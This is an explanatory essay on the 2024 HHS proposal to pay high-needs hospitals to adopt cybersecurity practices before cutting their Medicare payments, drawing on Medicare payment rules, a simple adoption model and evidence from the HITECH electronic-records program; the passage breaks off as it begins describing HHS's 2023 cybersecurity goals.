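# Paying Hospitals to Improve Cybersecurity Before Penalizing Them: The 2024 HHS Proposals and What They Suggest for Frontier AI Security

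## How Medicare pays hospitals, and why a government might pay first and penalize later

In March 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed paying about 2,000 high-needs hospitals (those that are rural or small, or that treat many low-income patients) to adopt basic cybersecurity practices. Starting in fiscal year 2029, HHS would cut Medicare payments to hospitals that had not adopted them. The proposal was part of President Biden's budget request. The request does not bind Congress, as the American Hospital Association (AHA) noted in *White House releases FY 2025 budget request* (2024), and Congress never enacted the proposal.

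In a subsidy-then-penalty sequence, the government first pays organizations to adopt a practice and later, on a date announced in advance, begins penalizing those that have not. Whether this order makes sense for hospitals depends on how Medicare pays them and what the law already required of them.

### What Medicare pays for a hospital stay

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people 65 and older and some younger people with disabilities. For most inpatient stays, it pays the hospital an amount set before the year begins by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs the program. The hospital keeps the difference if treating the patient costs less than that amount, and usually absorbs the loss if it costs more.

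The calculation starts from a national base payment. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) sets out the steps in *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised 2025). For fiscal year 2026, the base was $6,753 for operating costs such as wages and supplies, plus $524 for capital costs such as rent and depreciation. CMS adjusts both amounts for local wages, then multiplies them by the weight for the patient's category, one of 772 based on condition and treatment. In an area with average wages, a stay with a weight of 1.5 would bring in about $10,900. Hospitals get more if they train doctors, treat many poor patients, or have an extraordinarily expensive case.

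Each year CMS raises the base payment to keep up with the prices of what hospitals buy. It tracks those prices with an index called the market basket, and the index's forecast rise for the year is the market basket increase. For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, CMS forecast an increase of 3.2 percent. It subtracted 0.9 percentage points for expected productivity gains, leaving a raise of 2.3 percent, according to CMS's fact sheet *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

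Some hospitals get less than that. CMS already withholds part of the market basket increase from hospitals that fail to report data on the quality of their care, and a larger part from hospitals that fail to use electronic health records in the ways it specifies. A summary for hospital finance staff, HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), gives the results for 2027:

| What the hospital fails | Share of the market basket increase it loses | Change in its payment rate |
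|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | +2.3% |
| Quality reporting | One quarter | +1.5% |
| Use of electronic records | Three quarters | −0.1% |
| Both | All | −0.9% |

The last row is negative because CMS subtracts the productivity adjustment even when a hospital loses the whole market basket increase. That hospital's payment rate falls in dollar terms while its costs are rising. By law, each of these reductions lasts one year, so a hospital that complies the next year returns to the full rate, while one that keeps failing receives a new reduction every year.

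In 2024, Medicare and its patients paid 3,095 hospitals $104.6 billion for inpatient care at base rates, according to MedPAC's *Hospital inpatient and outpatient services* (2026). That averages about $34 million per hospital, so losing a 3.2 percent increase would cost the average hospital around $1.1 million a year.

The penalty is small relative to a hospital's whole budget. Medicare's inpatient and outpatient payments together make up about 13 percent of hospitals' operating revenue, and losing one year's inpatient increase would reduce that revenue by roughly a quarter of one percent. It is still a strong incentive, because a hospital facing the cut has the same patients to treat at the same cost, so every dollar lost comes out of its surplus, which is thin at many hospitals. The average operating margin across all payers was 6.5 percent in 2024, but hospitals spent about $112 on Medicare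 patients for every $100 they received for them, and a hospital with a total margin of 1 percent would lose about a quarter of that margin. MedPAC also points out that private insurers rely on Medicare's rates in setting their own, so a cut may affect more of a hospital's revenue than Medicare's share, depending on how its contracts are written. CMS can also impose the cut by simply paying less, without suing anyone or collecting a fine.

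Critical access hospitals, the small and mostly rural hospitals with 25 or fewer beds, have no yearly increase for CMS to withhold because Medicare pays them according to their reasonable costs. MedPAC counted 1,370 of them. HHS therefore proposed a separate cut of up to 1 percent of their payments. Because their payments are based on costs, Medicare also covers its share of the extra cost when they spend more on security, whereas a hospital on fixed rates gets nothing back from Medicare for the same spending.

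### The duty that already existed

Hospitals had a legal duty to protect patient data long before 2024. HHS issued the Security Rule in 2003 under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law of 1996. The rule applies to covered entities, which are health plans, nearly all health care providers, and claims clearinghouses (companies that convert bills and pass them between providers and insurers). Since 2013 HHS has also enforced it directly against business associates, the companies that handle patient information for covered entities.

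The rule centers on a risk analysis. Each organization must identify threats to the electronic patient information it holds, then adopt "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards. In deciding what is reasonable, it may weigh its size and complexity, its existing technology, the cost of the measures, and the likelihood and severity of the risks. Some safeguards are mandatory, while others, including encryption of stored data, are "addressable". If a hospital judges an addressable safeguard unreasonable in its circumstances, it may document why and use an equivalent measure, or go without if no equivalent is reasonable either.

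HHS had a decent reason for writing the rule this way, since the same text had to cover both a single dentist and a national hospital chain, and had to remain usable as technology changed. But the flexibility led to uneven security. A hospital can legitimately choose a weaker measure because of cost, so a poor hospital could comply with less protection than a rich one, and two similar hospitals could study the same risk and reach different conclusions. The loose wording also makes the rule hard to enforce, because an investigator who finds no encryption must still show that the hospital's reasoning was bad to establish a violation.

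The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, was also short of staff and money. According to a budget summary by CHIME (2024), an association of health care information executives, HHS wanted $57 million for the office in fiscal year 2025, $17 million more than in 2023, because reports of large breaches had risen by 101 percent between 2018 and 2022. That rise is good evidence that the office's workload grew, but weak evidence about hospitals in particular, because it includes breaches at insurers and vendors and because attackers became more active over the same years. In December 2024, HHS proposed to tighten the rule itself.

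Hospitals already had a mandate (a legal duty to adopt a practice) when HHS made its budget proposal, but it required only reasonable security, and HHS now wanted them to adopt particular practices. This leaves open why the government should pay hospitals to adopt them.

### Willing and able

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organization's files and demand money to restore them. A hospital that is attacked loses revenue and pays for repairs. Its patients may wait longer for treatment or find their records for sale, neighboring hospitals receive its ambulances, and insurers and suppliers that exchange data with it have to cut their connections. Most of this harm never shows up in the hospital's accounts. Economists call harms that fall on others externalities, and they usually lead an organization to invest less in security than would be best for everyone a breach affects. HHS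 gave a similar reason for its proposal. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter from a group through which health organizations share information about threats, reported that HHS had pointed to hospitals' potential lack of incentives to prioritize cybersecurity.

Other hospitals have a simpler problem. They would like better security and cannot pay for it.

The two problems call for two separate conditions. Let C be the cost of adopting a set of security practices, and b the private benefit, meaning the losses the hospital expects to spare itself. Let s be the subsidy that the government pays to hospitals that adopt. P is the size of the penalty for not adopting, and q is the probability, in the hospital's own judgment, that the government will really enforce it. A hospital that adopts ends up with b + s − C. A hospital that does not adopt expects to lose qP. Adopting is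 the better choice when b + s − C is at least −qP, or, after rearranging, when

b + s + qP ≥ C.

This is the adoption condition. It omits the harm to patients and neighbors, which is an externality. A subsidy or a penalty is a way to make the hospital act as if it bore that harm itself.

The cash condition is that the hospital can pay the part of the bill that the subsidy leaves over:

C − s ≤ cash available.

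Only the subsidy helps here, because threatening a penalty or preventing a breach three years from now doesn't give the hospital cash today. The condition also assumes that the subsidy arrives in time to pay the vendors. If it came as a reimbursement a year later, the hospital would have to find the full C itself.

A hypothetical hospital shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose the practices cost $900,000, the private benefit is $300,000, and the hospital has $600,000 in cash. The government offers a $400,000 subsidy and threatens penalties totaling $1.2 million. The hospital puts the chance of enforcement at 0.6, so the expected penalty is $720,000.

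| Policy | b + s + qP (must reach $900,000) | C − s (must not exceed $600,000) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $900,000 | Unwilling and unable |
| Subsidy alone | $700,000 | $500,000 | Able but unwilling |
| Penalty alone | $1,020,000 | $900,000 | Willing but unable |
| Both | $1,420,000 | $500,000 | Adopts |

With the subsidy alone, the hospital could afford the practices but declines, because adopting them would still leave it $200,000 worse off. With the penalty alone, it wants to adopt them but can't afford to, so it pays the penalty and stays as insecure as before, with less money to fix the problem. The AHA (2024) made a similar complaint to Congress in April 2024, that cutting Medicare payments would take away resources hospitals need to fight cybercrime. This is a strong objection to a penalty on its own. It is much weaker when a hospital has had the money to comply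 before the penalty begins, and it has almost no weight for a hospital that had plenty of cash all along.

The combination also costs the government less than a subsidy large enough to work by itself. The government would have to pay this hospital $600,000 to persuade it with money alone, but with the penalty in place, $300,000 is enough to meet both conditions. The subsidy also allows the penalty to work when the hospital thinks enforcement is less likely. The hospital must think enforcement at least 50 percent likely before it wants to adopt without a subsidy, but only about 17 percent likely if it is offered $400,000.

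None of this justifies paying every hospital. If the invented hospital had $2 million in the bank, the penalty alone would persuade it to invest, and the subsidy would change nothing. Such unnecessary payments can make up much of a program's spending. *Designing Dynamic Subsidies to Spur Adoption of New Technologies* (Langer and Lemoine, 2018) cites an energy-efficiency program in Mexico in which about half of those who took the subsidy would have adopted the technology without it. MedPAC's figures suggest that some American hospitals lack the cash to invest but most do not, since hospitals' access to capital improved in 2024. HHS's plan to start with about 2,000 high-needs hospitals is consistent with this. A loan could also provide the cash at lower public cost if the hospital could afford to repay it, but many of the hospitals in question probably could not.

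### Why the order might matter

A government could meet both conditions by paying and penalizing in the same year, but there are practical and political reasons to pay first. The practical reason is that hospitals need time to choose systems, install them and hire people to run them, and a penalty that starts before they could have finished punishes them for a delay they couldn't avoid. Most of the research behind the political reasons concerns climate policy, where governments have often subsidized clean energy before taxing pollution.

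When a government first acts on climate change, the companies that stand to lose are rich and organized, while those that would gain hardly exist. *Step-by-Step* (Legal Planet, 2024), a post on an environmental law blog, therefore concludes that the first policies should aim to build up groups that will support later ones. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Meckling and colleagues, 2015) argues that subsidies do this by helping to create low-carbon industries, which then join the coalition for carbon regulation. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) generalizes the idea and lists four barriers to strict policy: its cost, opposition from groups that profit from the status quo, weak institutions, and free riding by other jurisdictions. A sequence of policies succeeds when an early one lowers one of these barriers enough for a stricter one to pass.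 It can also fail, if the early policy crowds out the later one or locks in an inefficient arrangement.

There is fairly good evidence that governments follow such sequences. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, found a consistent pattern of policies leading toward carbon pricing in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. The evidence that the early policies caused the later ones is weaker. Pahle and colleagues write that demonstrating this would require identifying a barrier, explaining exactly how the earlier policy lowered it, and showing that a stricter policy followed as a result. They concede that this is very hard to do in practice.

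Hospitals fit the theory only in part. A solar subsidy creates solar companies, and the carbon tax that follows falls on others, chiefly companies that burn or sell coal, oil and gas. Under the HHS proposal, the same hospitals would have received the money and faced the penalty. Support for enforcement would have had to come from security vendors or from hospitals that had already complied. That coalition is plausible but weaker, and the hospitals' trade associations might as easily have asked for another round of subsidies. In this case, early money most clearly lowers the barrier of cost.

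Early subsidies also don't remove the need for a penalty. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, simulated the US economy under different orders of subsidy and carbon price. Their scenarios, which Clark describes in *How Climate Policies that Incentivize and Penalize Can Drive the Clean Energy Transition*, included some in which penalties followed 10 or 20 years of incentives. To reach the same long-run emissions, policies that started with subsidies still needed later penalties about as large as those in policies that started with penalties. For the invented hospital, by contrast, each dollar of subsidy reduced the expected penalty needed by a dollar. The results differ because paying for a wind farm does not close a coal plant, and closing coal plants is most of the task, whereas a hospital that adopts the practices has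 done what the government wanted. But the hospital must pay for software licenses and salaries every year. Once the subsidy has run out, it no longer reduces the penalty needed, and the hospital will keep the practices going only if the year's private benefit and expected penalty together cover the year's cost.

The prospect of a larger subsidy can also lead hospitals to delay adoption. Suppose the managers of the invented hospital, which is ready to adopt with its $400,000 subsidy, hear that Congress may raise the amount to $600,000 next year. If the private benefit of $300,000 builds up evenly over five years, waiting one year gives up $60,000 for a chance to gain $200,000. The hospital gains financially, on average, by waiting if the managers think the raise is more than 30 percent likely, but it remains exposed to attacks in the meantime. A penalty on a fixed date limits how long hospitals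 can wait for a larger subsidy, and the government can further weaken the incentive to wait by promising early adopters any later increase.

Langer and Lemoine studied this kind of waiting with data on rooftop solar panels in California, where a program spent nearly $2.2 billion on subsidies between 2007 and 2014. They name federal payments to hospitals for electronic medical records as another subsidy of this type. A government trying to save money would like to start with a low subsidy for the most eager buyers and raise it later for reluctant ones. Buyers who expect the increase wait for it, but in the simulations this alone added only 4 percent to public spending. When buyers expected the panels themselves to improve, the government had to spend five times as much as it would have with shortsighted buyers, because it had to pay people not to wait. Hospitals have less reason to expect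 the price of security to fall steeply, since much of the cost is staff. But in the model, the government announces a schedule and keeps to it. A hospital watching a proposal in Congress doesn't know the amount or the date, and may hold back until it does.

The same uncertainty applies to the penalty, and it can make the whole policy fail. If the invented hospital puts the chance of enforcement at 0.1 instead of 0.6, the expected penalty falls to $120,000. The left side of the adoption condition is then $820,000, so the hospital does not adopt even with the subsidy.

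Hospital managers have reason for that kind of doubt. Extra Medicare payments to certain small and rural hospitals were due to expire on December 31, 2026. When CMS announced its 2027 rates, it noted that legislation had extended these payments in the past and estimated the cost of another extension. Managers who have seen Congress repeatedly postpone scheduled cuts will discount the next one. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Before the deadline, the government wants hospitals to believe in the penalty so that they act. Once the deadline arrives, the hospitals that have not complied are likely to include some of the poorest, and taking money from them looks like a bad idea even to people who supported the law. Hospitals can foresee this, so a commitment is credible only if the government has made it hard for itself to back out, for instance by writing the penalty into a payment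 formula that runs unless Congress votes to stop it. The existing penalties for quality reporting and electronic records work this way, and CMS applies them every year. With a new penalty, the doubt is about whether it will take effect in the first year.

A penalty that is years away has less effect, even when hospitals believe it will be enforced. *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption* (De Groote and Verboven, 2019) found that households in a solar program heavily discounted the future payments they would receive for producing electricity. Hospitals are not households, but one that is short of cash has reason to behave similarly. If the invented hospital discounts the future at 15 percent a year and the penalty is five years off, $1.2 million shrinks to about $600,000. With the chance of enforcement back at 0.6, the penalty alone would no longer persuade the hospital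 to adopt, but the penalty and subsidy together still would.

Whether hospitals believe the penalty will be enforced also depends partly on the subsidy. If the early money reaches the hospitals that need it and most of them adopt the required practices, few will be left to penalize at the deadline, and Congress will have little reason to postpone the penalties. If the money is late or too small, many hospitals will miss the deadline, each can point to the others, and Congress will probably postpone the penalties. Hospitals that expect a postponement from the start will not spend the money to comply.

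## 2009 to 2018: the program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and then cut payments

When HHS made its proposal in 2024, American hospitals had already been through one program that began with subsidies and moved to penalties. Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in February 2009 as part of a stimulus law. The act offered hospitals and doctors extra federal money from 2011 for using electronic health records (EHRs), and from fiscal year 2015 it reduced Medicare payments to hospitals that did not use them.

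In 2009, only 11.8 percent of the hospitals eligible for the money had even a basic electronic record system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR adoption gap between MU eligible, non-eligible hospitals 'growing'*.

### What hospitals had to do

To earn Medicare's money, a hospital had to show "meaningful use" of a certified system, meaning one that had passed outside testing, and not just buy one. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (2010), a final rule issued 17 months after the act, set out the first criteria, known as Stage 1. Hospitals therefore knew the amounts and dates well before they knew exactly what they had to do.

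Most of Stage 1 involved entering basic facts into the system. The list for doctors, which resembled the one for hospitals, had 15 compulsory measures and ten optional ones, from which each doctor chose five. For instance, a doctor had to record the known health problems of more than 80 percent of patients and order medication by computer for more than 30 percent of the patients who took any. Other measures required very little, such as a single test of whether the system could exchange clinical information.

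One of the program's compulsory measures required doctors and hospitals to conduct or review a security risk analysis under the HIPAA Security Rule and correct the deficiencies they found. The law already required this, so the program was paying them partly for meeting an existing duty.

To claim payments, hospitals entered their figures on a government website and formally stated that they met the measures, a process called attestation. No outsider had to check the claim before the hospital was paid.

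CMS meant to raise the requirements over time. Its Stage 2 rule also revised parts of Stage 1 and specified the payment cuts (CMS, 2012). *Medicare and Medicaid Programs Electronic Health Record Incentive Program Stage 3* (CMS, 2015) proposed moving everyone to a single stage, with reporting for a full calendar year. In 2018 CMS renamed the program the Promoting Interoperability Programs, and the 2027 rates still include its penalty for not using electronic records.

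### One hospital's payments

The formula for most hospitals, which CMS's *EHR Incentive Program for Medicare Hospitals* (2013) explains with examples, was

payment = initial amount × Medicare share × transition factor.

The initial amount was $2 million plus $200 for each patient the hospital discharged in the year, from the 1,150th to the 23,000th. No hospital's initial amount could exceed $6,370,400.

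The Medicare share was roughly the fraction of a hospital's work done for Medicare patients. CMS divided the days Medicare patients spent in the hospital's beds by the total for all patients, after reducing that total in proportion to the hospital's charity care. If charity care made up 10 percent of a hospital's charges, CMS counted only 90 percent of its total bed-days. This adjustment raised the Medicare share, and therefore the payment, for hospitals that provided more charity care.

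The transition factor made the payments decline. For hospitals that started by 2013, it was 1 in the first year, then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in the next three.

A new hypothetical example is a hospital that discharges 6,149 patients a year. It earns $200 for each of the last 5,000, which, added to the $2 million base amount, makes its initial amount $3 million. Medicare patients fill 45 percent of its bed-days and charity care accounts for 10 percent of its charges, so its Medicare share is 0.45 ÷ 0.9, or 0.5. The penalty calculation also assumes that Medicare pays the hospital $20 million a year at base rates and that the market basket increase is 2.5 percent every year. The shares of the increase that hospitals lost come from CMS's *2016 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet*.

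| Fiscal year | Payment if the hospital qualifies from 2011 | Share of the increase it loses if it never qualifies | Cut if it never qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $1,500,000 | None | $0 |
| 2012 | $1,125,000 | None | $0 |
| 2013 | $750,000 | None | $0 |
| 2014 | $375,000 | None | $0 |
| 2015 | $0 | One quarter | $125,000 |
| 2016 | $0 | One half | $250,000 |
| 2017 and every later year | $0 | Three quarters | $375,000 |

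The hospital could collect $3.75 million in all, though a general cut in federal spending later took 2 percent off the last two payments, about $22,500. If it refused to adopt, it would lose $750,000 by the end of 2017, and its total losses would not reach $3.75 million until 2025. A hospital deciding in 2011 would also have discounted the later years. At 15 percent a year, the subsidy was worth about $3.3 million in 2011 money, while the cuts were worth about $1.4 million even if the hospital expected them to go on forever, so the subsidy was a much larger incentive in 2011. From 2015 on, the penalty was the only incentive left for this hospital, which had to demonstrate meaningful use again each year to avoid it.

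The schedule also discouraged hospitals from waiting past 2013 to start. A hospital that started in 2013 received the same four payments as one that started in 2011, only two years later. Starting in 2014 reduced the invented hospital's total to $2.25 million, and starting in 2015 reduced it to $1.125 million. Langer and Lemoine's solar buyers had a reason to wait for a larger subsidy, whereas waiting could not increase a hospital's subsidy under HITECH.

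Medicare paid a hospital only after it had bought a records system, installed it and used it well enough to attest that it met the program's requirements, so the subsidy did little for hospitals that lacked the cash to buy one. Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, handled this better because in the first year it would pay a provider just for adopting, implementing or upgrading a system. By September 2018, hospitals had received about $3.0 billion in these first-year payments, out of $6.7 billion in Medicaid incentives, according to program data from CMS (2018).

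Syrop, in *EHR Adoption in US Hospitals Progresses but Challenges Persist*, described a study in which 75 percent of hospitals had at least a basic electronic record by 2014, but small and rural ones lagged and faced the penalties that were about to begin. Lack of cash is a likely reason, though such hospitals also find it harder to hire technical staff. Congress had made some allowance for them. CMS calculated the payments of critical access hospitals separately and added 20 percentage points to their Medicare share. Hospitals could also apply for a hardship exception from the penalty if they lacked adequate internet access, had only just opened, had suffered something like a natural disaster, or had a vendor whose product was certified late, but not on the grounds that they couldn't afford a system.

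By October 2018, Medicare had paid $15.2 billion to hospitals and $9.6 billion to doctors and other professionals, for a total of $24.8 billion (CMS, *Medicare Incentive Payments*, 2018). Medicaid had paid another $13.1 billion (CMS, 2018). Together the two programs had paid about $37.9 billion, of which roughly $22 billion went to hospitals.

### How many would have adopted anyway

Hospitals adopted electronic records quickly once the payments began. That alone doesn't show that the payments were responsible, because computers were getting cheaper and better and many hospitals already planned to buy a system.

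The best-known attempt to isolate the program's effect uses the law's eligibility rule, which gave money to short-term acute care hospitals but not to psychiatric, rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that the share of eligible hospitals with an electronic record rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the program and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 points to 3.3.

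Annual growth in adoption rose by 11 percentage points among eligible hospitals and by 3.2 points among ineligible hospitals, which received no money. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, assuming that growth among eligible hospitals would also have risen by 3.2 points without the program. The remaining 7.8 points a year are the program's estimated effect, which adds up to 39 points over the five years from 2011 to 2015.

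The estimate depends on the two groups otherwise speeding up adoption equally, and there are reasons to doubt that they would have. Rehabilitation hospitals operate differently from general hospitals with emergency departments. The ineligible hospitals also started further behind. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals Ineligible for Federal Meaningful Use Have Low Rates of EHR Adoption* gives early adoption rates of 6 percent for long-term, 4 percent for rehabilitation and 2 percent for psychiatric hospitals, against 12 percent for eligible ones. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first and then fast, so adoption may have been about to speed up more at the eligible hospitals whatever Congress did. Software vendors may also have concentrated on their subsidized customers and neglected the rest, which would make the gap larger than the true effect.

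Walker, Mora and colleagues (2016), in *Meaningful Use of EHRs Among Hospitals Ineligible for Incentives*, made a similar comparison for 2009 to 2013 and also found that all three types of ineligible hospitals were well behind eligible ones. By 2013, 58.5 percent of eligible hospitals had at least a basic electronic record. The study confirms the gap but adds little about its cause, because its comparison group has the same weakness.

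Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2015), in *Investment subsidies and the adoption of electronic medical records in hospitals*, estimated what eligible independent hospitals, those that do not belong to a chain, would have done without HITECH. Because Congress passed the act unexpectedly, hospitals could not have been delaying adoption in 2008 to wait for the subsidy. Adoption among these hospitals rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011. The researchers estimate that it would have reached 67 percent without the incentives, which means about two thirds of the increase would have happened anyway. They estimate that adoption would still have reached 77 percent by 2013, two years later than it did.

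They also estimated that each additional adoption cost $48 million, several times what any single hospital could collect. The cost was so high because the government paid every hospital that qualified. For every ten hospitals that had adopted a system by 2011 because of the program, there were 67 that would have had one anyway and could claim the same money.

Much of the apparent conflict between these two studies comes from what they measured. Dranove and colleagues start from an adoption rate of 48 percent in 2008, while adoption of basic records, as usually counted, was still around 12 percent in 2009, so they must have been counting much simpler systems. It's plausible that simple systems would have spread soon without a subsidy and that fuller ones would not have.

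The studies also cover different periods. Dranove and colleagues stop in 2011, the first year of payments, when they find an effect of 10 percentage points. Adler-Milstein and Jha's estimate implies about 8 points for that year. But they find that the gap between hospitals with and without the program kept widening through 2015, while Dranove and colleagues estimate that it would have closed within about two years.

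Adler-Milstein and Jha thought that electronic records were probably already in many hospitals' long-term plans and that the incentives may have moved the purchase forward, according to Healthcare Innovation's *What New Research Says About Which Federal Financial Incentives Produce Health System*. The safest reading is that HITECH sped up adoption, by at least a couple of years for simple systems and probably longer for fuller ones, and that it paid many hospitals for something they were going to do anyway. Improving cybersecurity two years sooner could help a lot, since a hospital can be attacked in either of those years. But the same result is also a reason not to pay hospitals that don't need the money.

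### The subsidy or the penalty?

None of these studies separates the effect of the subsidy from that of the expected penalty. Eligible hospitals faced both, and the ineligible hospitals in Adler-Milstein and Jha's comparison faced neither. The adoption condition adds the subsidy and the expected penalty together, so we can't tell from a hospital's adoption which of them was decisive.

The dates don't separate the effect of the subsidy from that of the cuts either. The first cut came in October 2014, but adoption before then was not necessarily due to the subsidy alone, because hospitals knew about the cuts from the start. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) set out the schedule of penalties in a note dated March 4, 2009, two weeks after the act became law. The deadline for avoiding the first cut also came before the cut itself, because CMS generally based each year's cut on a hospital's reporting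 two years before. A hospital that first demonstrated meaningful use in 2013 avoided the cut in 2015.

Asking people about their motives has not helped much. In a federal survey of doctors reported by Healthcare Dive, 62 percent of those who adopted electronic records after the act cited financial incentives or penalties, but the survey combined the two in a single answer. Twenty-three percent of those who adopted before the act, when the HITECH payments and penalties did not yet exist, gave the same answer, so some doctors must have misremembered or been thinking of other payments.

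Hospitals that took part only in the Medicaid program and did not bill Medicare might offer a better comparison, because they could receive a subsidy but were exempt from the Medicare cuts. If they adopted electronic records as fast as similar hospitals that faced the cuts, the threat of cuts probably added little. However, there are few such hospitals, and they are unusual in other ways.

The remaining evidence is the size of the incentives, which suggests that the subsidy influenced the decision to adopt more than the penalty did. For the invented hospital, the subsidy was worth more than twice as much as the penalty, even assuming the penalty was certain. However, hospital boards may react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. HITECH is therefore decent evidence that combining a subsidy with a penalty works, but it doesn't show how well either would have worked alone.

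### Were attesting hospitals safer?

HITECH aimed to increase the adoption of electronic records, so counting adopters is a fair test of whether it worked. The goal for cybersecurity is fewer and less harmful breaches, and there is less evidence on whether meaningful use affected how often breaches happened or how much harm they did.

Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied the question directly. They matched hospitals that had attested to Stage 1 with hospitals that had not but had looked about equally likely to, and then compared how the number of breaches changed in each group. The results depended on the kind of breach:

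| Kind of breach | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No continued improvement in the following year |
| Internal and accidental, such as an employee's mistake | More | Fewer |
| Internal and malicious, such as an employee stealing records | No link | No link |

The result for accidental breaches makes sense if staff made mistakes with an unfamiliar system and then learned to use it. Better detection might also explain part of it, because electronic systems, unlike paper charts, can log who opened a record.

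The result for external breaches matters more here, and it is only mildly encouraging. A hospital preparing to attest had to carry out a risk analysis and fix what it found, which may well have closed some obvious holes. If the hospital then did nothing more with the analysis, that would explain why Kwon and Johnson found an early gain and no further gain in the second year. However, hospitals chose when to attest. Matching can account for differences that researchers can see, such as size, but not for ones they can't, such as a new manager who cares about security and also wants the incentive money. Such managers may have reduced the breaches, and attestation may have had little effect.

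*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals to examine how compliance and actual security affect each other. It found that compliance made no difference to security in hospitals with mature security operations, presumably because they were already doing more than the rules required. If that's right, a basic standard mostly helps hospitals that are below it, which is an argument for funding those hospitals first.

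### What the auditors found

Another, simpler problem with attestation is that the statements may be untrue. The HHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, audited the payments to doctors and other professionals in *Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017). The auditors randomly sampled 100 of the 250,470 professionals who had received money between May 2011 and June 2014, and asked each for evidence that they had met the requirements.

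Fourteen of the 100 professionals in the sample had not shown meaningful use. Twelve could not document the measures they had attested to. Another had reported on 90 days when the rules required a full year, and the last had seen fewer than 20 percent of his patients at a location with certified technology, when the minimum was 50 percent. The auditors estimated that CMS had wrongly paid $729 million, or about 12 percent of the $6.1 billion it had spent on professionals. Because the sample was small, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 22 percent.

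Six of the professionals could not produce a security risk analysis, the document most often missing. Some may have done the analysis without keeping a record of it. But the auditors asked only for paperwork, which made the check easy to pass. A doctor whose server was unprotected could have passed with an analysis that looked thorough.

The inspector general blamed the professionals for not keeping records and CMS for conducting only minimal reviews of what they claimed. CMS replied that it already ran audits aimed at the riskiest cases. The inspector general's office answered that these audits were missing errors of the kind it had found, and it continued to recommend random checks. It had a point, because audits aimed at suspicious files are unlikely to catch a doctor whose file shows nothing suspicious.

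Hospitals appear to have done far better in a later audit, but that audit dealt with a different question. It covered $10.8 billion in payments to hospitals from January 2013 to September 2017 and found net errors of $93.6 million. The head of CMS welcomed the finding that over 99 percent of the money was correct (Medicare Agent News, 2019). The errors were in the numbers that CMS had taken from hospitals' cost reports and used in its formula. One of the auditors' recommendations was to include bed-days for labor and delivery, according to Health Data Management's *OIG*. An audit like this can show that CMS calculated a hospital's payment correctly, but not that the hospital met the criteria for receiving it.

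As a result, neither audit gives a failure rate for hospitals' statements about security. The rate was probably lower than for doctors, since hospitals have compliance departments and had more money at stake, but that is a guess. The missing rate matters for the 2024 Senate bill, which also used attestation.

### From records to security

Some of HITECH carries over easily to cybersecurity. Congress wrote the penalty into the Medicare payment formula, and it took effect on the announced date, even though Congress often postpones such cuts. It probably helped that about three quarters of hospitals had a basic electronic record system by then, so few had reason to object. CMS also showed that it could calculate subsidies for thousands of hospitals from data they already reported, and could reward early adopters by reducing the payments over time.

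Electronic record systems are unusually well suited to subsidies because an outside body can test them before anyone buys them, and an inspector who visits the hospital can see whether the nurses are using them. Security is harder to verify because it depends on the whole organization, and much of it consists of incidents that did not happen. A hospital can buy a good tool for detecting intruders but have no one watching it at night, or require two-step login for every employee but forget the account of a contractor who left last year. Certifying the tool would not reveal either problem, and neither would the hospital's attestation if its managers did not know.

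The other big difference between electronic records and security is what happens when the payments stop. A hospital that has adopted electronic records would find it very hard to return to paper, since its staff, billing and patient histories all depend on the system, so there is little need for a yearly penalty to keep it from doing so. A hospital can let its security lapse much more easily. It saves money immediately if it leaves a vacancy unfilled or puts off replacing old equipment, and nobody outside notices. A yearly penalty could prevent this only if CMS could tell that the security had lapsed.

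Security requirements also go out of date because attackers work around whatever defenses hospitals commonly adopt. Recording a patient's allergies, by contrast, was as useful in 2018 as in 2011. CMS took about two years to get from its first set of criteria to its second, and nearly three more to propose its third. That pace was tolerable for record-keeping requirements, and many hospitals would have preferred a slower one. If CMS revised a list of security practices at the same pace, hospitals could end up truthfully attesting to defenses that attackers had already learned to get past.

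## December 2023 and January 2024: the cybersecurity goals hospitals were asked to meet

Before HHS could pay hospitals for better security, it had to decide which practices to fund. On December 6, 2023, it published *Healthcare Sector Cybersecurity* (2023), a concept paper on its plans for the whole sector, in which it announced that it would draw up a list of these practices.

### The concept paper

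HHS started from the rising number of data breaches in health care. Large breaches, meaning those that affect at least 500 people, rose from 369 in 2018 to 712 in 2022, an increase of 93 percent, and those involving ransomware rose by 278 percent, according to the law firm King & Spalding. These counts, like the similar figure in the later budget request, cover more than hospitals.

HHS planned four steps, which Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Plans to Offer Incentives for Cybersecurity Improvements* (2023) describes:

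1. Publish voluntary cybersecurity goals for health care, divided into "essential" and "enhanced" ones.
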